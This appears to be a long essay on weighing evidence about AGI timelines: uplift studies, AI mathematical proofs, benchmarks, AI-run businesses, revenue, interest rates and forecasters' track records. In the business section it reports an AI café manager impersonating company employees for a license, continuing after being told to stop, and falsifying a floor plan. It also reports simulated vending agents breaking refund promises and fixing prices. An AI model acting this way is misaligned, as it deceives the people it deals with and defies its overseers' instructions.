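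The study would take little effort relative to the importance of the decisions that depend on its result, and repeating the tasks would show whether the speedup from AI is growing. But people would only estimate how long the tasks take without AI. The tasks would also have clear specifications, so the study wouldn't measure how much AI helps people decide what to build.

A better study would randomly assign whole research teams at an AI company to use the newest model, a model from a year earlier or no AI for about a month. Assigning teams instead of tasks would prevent people from saving their easiest work for AI. METR has suggested a similar study in which survey respondents would have some chance of actually losing their AI tools for a month.

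The teams would agree on their research goals beforehand and have equal compute. Experienced researchers who didn't know which team had used which model would judge how much each had achieved. Some teams without AI would get two or three times as long, and the extra time they needed to match the teams with AI would be used to convert those judgments into an uplift. Another group could get more compute instead of better AI, which would test Tadepalli's conversion directly.

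The study wouldn't need to be large, because the competing estimates are so far apart. Suppose the speed of equally equipped teams typically varies by a factor of about 1.65. With 20 teams in each group, a measured uplift of 2 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.8. Even with five teams in each group, a measured uplift of 7 would have an interval from about 3.4 to 14, which would rule out an uplift of 1.3.

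A company would have good reasons to refuse. If the uplift is large, taking AI away from a third of its researchers for a month would set its research back a lot, and some of them might quit. The comparison would also be slightly unfair to the teams without AI, who would be out of practice and using tools their colleagues had designed for agents. One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Comparing the newest model with a year-old one would avoid much of this. If the company properly measured the uplift from the oldest model once, it could then add up the gains from a series of such comparisons.

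Running the study twice, six months apart, would also measure how fast the uplift is growing. A rise from 2 to 3.3 would roughly match Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months, while a rise to only 2.7 would fit the 8-month column better.

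## Weighing mathematical breakthroughs, real-world work, revenue and market prices

Most people who change their minds about AGI do so after hearing that AI proved a famous theorem, that it can't run a café, or that an AI company's sales grew tenfold in a year, not after reading an uplift study. How far such news should move a timeline depends on how much more or less likely it would be if AGI were near than if AGI were far away.

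### Mathematics

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture, which mathematicians widely believed, was that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Wiblin reports that the model was a general language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It laid out the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, ruled them out until one was left, and worked on that one until it succeeded.

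Mathematicians have suggested several reasons why nobody disproved the conjecture earlier. Few of them were trying to, since they thought it was true. The disproof also borrows a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and it is so laborious that one person who had started on the same approach gave up.

The Navier–Stokes result in September was much bigger. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents turned an idea into a complete proof that a computer could check.

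These proofs refute the claim that AI can't produce original results, but they should change the forecasts only of people who believed it. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that language models can't do original work, and gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance if they can't and a 40% chance if they can. That forecaster's overall estimate is 19%, and the proofs should raise it to 40%. A second forecaster who uses the same conditional chances, but was only 5% sure that language models can't do original work, should move from 38% to 40%.

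Wiblin was close to the second forecaster, already assuming that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and so counting the unit distance result as ambiguous. But in July Wiblin was also a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, given how well the subject suits it. Anyone who had treated the shortage of big results as a reason for a longer timeline should have dropped that reason in September, when the Navier–Stokes proof came out.

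Some skeptics will reply that real originality means suddenly seeing a problem in a new way. Wiblin says such insights from AI would be significant new evidence, because companies don't directly train models to have them and the skill might carry over to AI research. This is a fair test, and Wiblin set it in advance. Failing it would tell us less than passing it, since Wiblin says human mathematicians also mostly apply familiar tools methodically.

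The proofs are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly. If one attempt at a theorem has a 0.1% chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, and a proof checker will identify it. (This example assumes independent attempts, but OpenAI's agents may have shared their work.) A café manager gets only one attempt at each morning's bread order. Someone who expects AGI to be late because most jobs are like the café manager's would have expected AI to solve hard mathematics anyway, so for them the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

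The effort behind these successes also matters. OpenAI hasn't said how many other problems it tried before the unit distance conjecture. The Navier–Stokes proof used up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. That is impressive in a different way, because a company can now put centuries of AI labor into one goal within a week, as long as it can recognize success.

### Running a business

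Running a café requires no new ideas, but no program can check whether a manager's decisions on a given day were right. If AI solves Millennium problems but struggles to run a café, then the lack of quick feedback is a bigger obstacle than the need for originality.

AI does very well on professional tasks that come with clear instructions. OpenAI's GDPval consists of computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI systems, which may rate AI work too highly, but less than a year earlier AI graders still preferred the human work.

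Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that is closer to a whole job. In a simulation, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. It starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which built the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

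Models finished the simulated vending business with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but most of that growth came early. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, finished with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In August, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). At the rate of growth between those two scores, AI would reach the human level of $63,000 in early 2029, rather than around April 2027 if scores kept growing tenfold a year. The comparison between the two scores is rough because the August figure comes from a version in which three models ran competing machines.

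The scores also partly measure ruthlessness. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and never paid it, and it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival. Wiblin notes that some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave better. The best strategy is also odd. It involves persuading suppliers to almost give their stock away and selling only high-margin items such as family-sized Doritos. A model could double its score by discovering this strategy without getting any better at running a real business.

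The AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real tasks, has had modest results. The models raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park and sold $200 worth of merchandise. In earlier years they forgot what they were doing and needed people to help them recover. Now their main problem is spending too long planning.

Andon Labs has gone furthest, by putting AI in charge of two real businesses. A Gemini-based agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, although Wiblin says it made up the floor plan in the application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol license, then tried again under another employee's name after being told to stop.

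The café's finances are poor. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first month and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, perhaps because earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model can take in at once. After two months, total sales were $10,378 and the bank balance was about $2,000. Early setup costs can't explain the later results. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

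The San Francisco shop is run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Its balance fell from $94,000 at opening to $64,000 about three months later, mostly because of rent. By September it was about $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Luna handles deliveries and schedules well enough for the clerk, Felix Carson, to call it a "decent manager". But it keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking Carson to pick it up. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

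Neither business has a human-run counterpart for comparison. Most new cafés fail, and a good manager might also have lost money on a San Francisco lease. The mistakes are more informative than the losses, because a person who wrote an attendance policy would probably remember it.

A failure in 2026 is also weak evidence about AGI, because it was likely whether or not timelines are short. Suppose the chance of AI running a profitable shop by now was 10% if timelines are short and 3% if they are not. A forecaster who gave short timelines a 30% chance should lower that to 28% after seeing the losses. A profit should have raised it to 59%. This fits Wiblin's view that a profitable AI-run shop would be a really big update, while continued losses are what most people expected.

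### Is the gap closing?

Wiblin thinks one of the most important open questions in AGI forecasting is whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks, with clear instructions and quick feedback, or at messy ones. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to become 20% better at mathematics but only 10% better at running a café.

Whether the gap between vending scores and time horizons seems to be closing depends on the period. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, vending scores grew tenfold, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, so the gap seemed to be closing slightly. From February to August 2026, the scores grew by about 40%, while the time horizon would have nearly tripled. The scores are also in dollars and the time horizon is in hours, which aren't comparable units.

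All-or-nothing scores on long office tasks can also hide progress. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark released in mid-2026, gives models about a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganized files and stakeholders who want different things. Fable 5 performed best but met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 84% of the time would meet all of them 3% of the time. Raising 84% to 95% would raise the overall score to 36%. An all-or-nothing score can therefore stay near zero for years and then climb quickly, so forecasters should also ask for partial scores.

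The answer depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves everything else. If the spillover is large, companies can keep training models on code and mathematics, and the models will also get better at tasks like running a shop. If it is small, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at management. AI companies may already know the size of the spillover from their own experiments, but Wiblin has found nothing published. An outside group could help answer the question by giving the same small business to AI agents and to human managers of varying experience, then repeating the comparison with new models every six months. This would show what level of human experience AI matches, which is easier to interpret than a bank balance.

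### Revenue

Todd calls revenue a favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies don't keep paying billions of dollars for something useless. They also aren't just buying because the price is below cost. Wiblin cites estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Together, the revenue and margins largely refute the old argument that AI is a toy.

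Anthropic's annualized revenue (roughly, a month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached $47 billion in May 2026. Over the previous five and a half months, it had grown at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that rate had continued, Anthropic's revenue would have matched the world's economic output in early 2028.

That growth rate did not last. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. At 47% a quarter, revenue grows about 4.6-fold a year and would reach an annual $100 trillion, most of the world's current output, in mid-2031. One quarter's results therefore delay the projected date by more than three years.

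Anthropic's revenue grew about 3.6-fold over the two quarters together, close to the 3.2-fold that its usual tenfold annual growth would give. So the spring boom and the slower summer are both weak evidence of a lasting change in its growth rate.

An industry's revenue growth can speed up even if no company in it grows any faster. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But throughout that period, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The table uses made-up starting revenues to show how combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company catches up.

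| Year | Company growing 3x a year | Company growing 10x a year | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 3.7x |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 181 | 4.9x |
| 3 | 243 | 1,000 | 1,243 | 6.9x |

The apparent acceleration in the last column comes entirely from the change in market share. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it was the larger company and had fewer customers to win from OpenAI. The first result is from the third quarter, when Anthropic grew more slowly than that.

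Forecasters have used revenue in two ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) took the simpler approach. It started with about $20 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies and extrapolated growth of 4.1-fold a year until revenue reached $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. The group admitted there was "something silly about this", since every earlier technology boom leveled off, but gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

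In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast revenue from AI capability instead of from the date. They found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended this relationship, and guessed how much the company would be earning when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. With this method, anything that speeds up or slows down AI progress also changes the revenue forecast. They also expected Anthropic's growth to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median, which looks wise after the third quarter.

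The weak point is the guess about how much revenue would correspond to AC. Starting from the third quarter's $68 billion a year and growing sixfold annually, the leading company would earn $300 billion a year in June 2027 and $3 trillion in September 2028. Either figure could correspond to AC. Lifland and colleagues note that revenue depends on things other than ability, such as profit margins and the share of chips a company uses to serve customers. They gave the method less weight than coding uplift.

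OpenAI's revenue this autumn shows how much those other things matter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. It had grown by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" and that its enterprise revenue rate doubled in the third quarter.

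The poor reception of GPT-6.2, which the reports partly blame, can't explain most of the two-month stall, because it came out in mid-November. The model also roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models improved while its revenue stood still, which suggests competition more than a slowdown in AI. Prices are also falling. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. When competition lowers prices, revenue can flatten while customers get more use out of AI.

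A long revenue stall across the whole industry would be more serious, because revenue also pays for AI progress. Wiblin estimates that companies are spending about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and will need roughly that much revenue a year to earn a good return. If they stop expecting that revenue, they will buy fewer chips, and AI will improve more slowly. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed on track for a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat and Anthropic's kept growing at its third-quarter pace, the total would be about $170 billion, a shortfall that gives companies little reason to cancel data centers.

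### Interest rates and other market prices

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a good check on those of forecasters. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue for watching real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for later. So if investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, they should save less, and real interest rates should be higher.

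A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year, the economy normally grows by 2%, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The table shows what a ten-year inflation-protected bond should then yield.

| What investors expect within ten years | Real yield |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3.0% |
| A 10% chance that AI makes people ten times richer | 3.9% |
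| A 10% chance that AI kills everyone | 4.1% |
| A 50% chance that AI makes people ten times richer | 8.8% |

If investors were as confident as the AI Futures Project, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. A 10% chance adds only about one percentage point, and changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily do the same.

Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either short timelines or the market was wrong. US Treasury data show that the yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds rose from about 1.5% then to about 2.5% in 2025. In the simple model, that rise would match a new one-in-four chance that, within 30 years, AI makes people 100 times richer than they would otherwise be. But large government deficits would also push yields up, and the yield alone isn't enough to distinguish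 the two causes.

The evidence on whether rates respond to such expectations is mixed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes. Investors may have expected more from the releases, or some people may have saved more because they feared losing their jobs. The sample of releases is small, and other news moved bonds in the same weeks.

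Markets can also react slowly. American shares hit a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. An investor who expects AGI could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as others came to agree, but the bet could lose money for years before then, and few funds can wait that long. Low interest rates are therefore a reason to doubt that AGI is near, though a modest one for a forecaster who has studied AI more closely than the typical bond trader.

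Share prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and by early December its shares were 45% higher. If investors thought it had a 10% chance of becoming worth $100 trillion, that chance alone would seem to be worth $10 trillion. But investors may expect governments or competitors to take most of the profits, and a dollar would matter less to shareholders if AI made the world that much richer.

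Todd proposes watching the price of computing instead. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026 and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do any remote job as well as a person, companies would bid up rents for scarce chips, perhaps to the $50 an hour that a typical American office worker earns. Rents have risen recently, but the rise is tiny compared with that 25-fold increase. Because rents mostly reflect what AI can do today, a large increase would be better evidence that human-level AI had arrived than that it was coming.

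### Productivity and slow adoption

The wider economy shows little sign of transformation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is about the average annual increase since 1947.

Low productivity growth in 2026 was likely whether AGI was three or thirty years away, because AI revenue was small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of an American economy of about $30 trillion. Even if all their customers were American and got three dollars of value for each dollar they spent, the total gain would be 1.2% of output, which ordinary fluctuations could hide.

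Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to stay gradual. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate stages. The last two require people and organizations to change how they work, and in areas such as medicine they have good reasons to be careful. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

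Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some customers are clearly adopting AI very quickly, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view. But programmers work with text files, can test the results and don't need a regulator's permission, so how quickly they adopt AI may be a poor guide to how quickly hospitals and courts will.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect a delay between the first AGI and large effects on jobs or growth, but a weak reason to expect AC to arrive late, because AI companies can adopt their own tools within days. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that AI will still need slow, real-world experience to learn many kinds of work. That depends on whether skills from checkable tasks carry over to messy ones, and the café is better evidence on this than the productivity figures are.

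### Results that would change minds

The thresholds in the table are judgments, and other forecasters may prefer their own.

| Evidence | What it bears on | Would support shorter timelines | Would support longer timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Original research with checkable results | AI invents a theory that mathematicians adopt, without anyone setting the problem | Major results stop in 2027 despite similar spending |
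| Vending and office benchmarks | Long tasks with slow feedback | Models honestly earn $63,000 on Vending-Bench 2 by mid-2027 | Scores barely move in 2027 while time horizons keep doubling |
| AI-run shop and café | Whole jobs | Either one covers all its costs, including the AI, for six months | Agents based on models from late 2027 still forget their own policies |
| Revenue | Usefulness, and money for chips | Anthropic grows tenfold in 2027 without taking customers from rivals | Total industry revenue stays flat for a year while prices hold steady |
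| Real interest rates | Investors' expectations | Long-term rates rise several points with no change in deficits or central bank policy | Rates stay flat even after bond investors start trading heavily on AI forecasts |
| Productivity | Effects on the economy, more than AI's abilities | Growth stays above 4% for two years | Growth stays near 2% after most firms have used capable agents for several years |

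## Learning from other forecasters and their track records

Few people have time to weigh all this evidence, so most timelines depend partly on what other forecasters think. Another person's update is useful evidence if they know something you don't. METR's staff, for example, saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment, so outsiders can learn more from their opinion than from rechecking the public figures. An update is also stronger evidence if it comes from someone who has been accurate on similar questions.

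Another person's forecast adds no evidence if it only repeats a source you have already counted, which can be hard to notice. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo had already deferred in part to Lifland and Greenblatt in his August 2026 forecast, on how fast AI's help with coding was growing. Someone who averages the three forecasters' predictions therefore counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's views more than once.

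### Who was right about the last 18 months

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

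Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were higher than those of most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The best score reached 94% by September 2026.

The table adds two of the panel's other forecasts. The coding result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the time horizons come from the institute's spring 2026 survey.

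| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on very hard coding problems (median expert) | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (median expert) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
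| Share of work tasks that AI assists (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Some of these misses are smaller than they look. The coding score of 33% means GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems. A reader of the survey pointed out that the best earlier models had solved only one each, but three in total, so GPT-5.2 added just two problems to what AI could already do.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too *high*.

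Todd gives two reasons for being too slow. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can seem to barely move just before it rises quickly.

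Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the following year the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. That is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

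A few people were too optimistic. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. Scoring predictions only as true or false hides how far off they were. McLau was wrong by a little over eight months, while the researchers' median was wrong by about 28 years.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

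An older tournament gives a cleaner comparison because everyone answered the same questions in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers forecasts by 169 experts and superforecasters on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions were about what AI would achieve, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

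| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are not independent, because one development, the unexpected success of large language models, largely explains all four. If they were independent, we could multiply each column and divide one product by the other, which would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters'. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio of about 2.5, which is a reason to lean toward the experts on AI but not to ignore the superforecasters.

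Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress on climate technology, so the superforecasters weren't simply cautious about all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. If forecasters can't beat a trend line on short-term questions, we need some other reason to trust them over the trend on long-term ones.

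One group forecast AI benchmarks well. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them recruited through X and its monthly newsletter, to predict results for the end of the year. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on cybersecurity (they predicted 62% and the result was 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% and 81%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the total reached $30 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

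Half of these respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents with longer timelines were slightly more accurate than those with shorter ones, but the difference was small, so these results don't show that people with short timelines understand AI better. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions barely correlated with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Accurate predictions about next year's benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

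### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has twice graded its own scenario by estimating how fast real events have moved compared with the story. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the first grading, covered events up to the end of 2025 and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.

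A single figure for the pace depends heavily on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, but averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Even for one measure, METR's time horizon, growth was 104% of the pace the group had intended to predict, but 66% of the pace on a graph it had published with an error.

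*AI 2027* got a poor grade on how much AI speeds up research because its starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial showing that AI slowed developers down. By the end of 2025, the real speed-up had only reached the level the scenario started from. The group says this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since AI's usefulness did grow a lot that year.

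In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of that increase may come from dropping old predictions from the grading, including the ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. Still, actual revenue is well above what the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The worst prediction was about how much the public would care about AI. China also hasn't merged its AI projects into a national effort, as far as the group knows.

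Dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace gives a date. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 90% of the pace this would take 23 months, until March 2027, and at 70% it would take 30 months, until October 2027. Lifland and colleagues use 75% and get mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved the forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) only one month earlier because of it.

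That restraint was sensible, because people can't yet grade the part of *AI 2027* in which AI speeds up its own development. A scenario with a much weaker feedback loop could have included the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 and received the same grade. The group also grades itself, although it publishes every prediction and result in a spreadsheet so others can check them.

### Does "too slow" mean that AGI is nearer?

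Suppose someone in early 2025 expected AGI in ten years, and AI then progressed 1.5 times as fast as they expected for 18 months. It seems natural to bring their AGI date forward, but how far depends on why they underestimated progress.

| What the 18 months showed | Change in the AGI date |
|---|---|
| The faster pace will last, and it covers everything AGI needs | 40 months earlier |
| Progress will now return to the expected pace | 9 months earlier |
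| AGI also needs a skill that the indicators miss, and that skill is still on its original ten-year schedule | None |

In the second row, AI made 27 months of expected progress in 18 months, so it is nine months ahead. In the first, the remaining 93 months of expected progress will take 62. In the third, the date doesn't change because it depends on the slowest part.

Todd's evidence favors the first row over the second, since the faster trend has now lasted two years. The third row is harder to dismiss, because the forecasts that were too slow are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, while those about GDP and jobs held up. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but *overestimated* growth in computing power and AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Epoch AI cites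 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarized this gap by saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The main evidence against Patel's view is revenue, which exceeded both camps' forecasts.

Forecasters who have already corrected the error shouldn't correct for it again. Todd fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since. The Metaculus median is now three years earlier than it was in January. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, though the superforecasters started lower.

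The panel's other answers suggest that it hadn't finished correcting its forecasts. In spring 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months, but didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which means the next doubling or so would take around three years. At four months per doubling, AI would go from 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months. Experts who chose 2030 because it felt comfortable should move their forecast earlier, unless they also had some reason to expect such a sudden slowdown.

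The choice of questions can also determine the conclusion. The anonymous AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. A reader would conclude that AI is overhyped, the opposite of Todd's conclusion. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions it can find, which tend to be extreme. Todd relied mostly on questions that survey organizers had written in advance and asked every participant, which is a much better test. But survey organizers like new, difficult benchmarks on which models score close to zero. A forecast of 14% can be too high by at most 14 points but too low by as many as 86, so the largest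 misses will mostly be underestimates.

### Seventy years of predicting AGI

Over the longer record, forecasters have instead tended to expect AI progress too soon. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years.

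In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found no support for it.

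This record is a good reason to distrust a date backed only by someone's authority. But we can't use it to judge whether forecasters as a group predict AGI too early, because if AGI hasn't arrived, every prediction whose date has passed was bound to be wrong. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2060 may have chosen a date that is far too late, but nobody can score that prediction until AGI exists.

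Predictions of narrower milestones are a fairer test because they can prove too early or too late. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 such milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that, taken together, they had got the pace of progress "just right". But researchers can do much worse, as the 2024 mathematics forecasts show.

Experts haven't kept pushing back their dates for AGI either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts said 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The two surveys used different definitions and had different respondents, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, if experts always placed AGI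 the same number of years away, those surveyed in 2026 should have given a date in the 2050s or 2060s.

No AGI forecast has yet been scored as correct, so we have to judge forecasters by their record on easier questions. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that forecasting organizations be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

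### Who has a reason to lean

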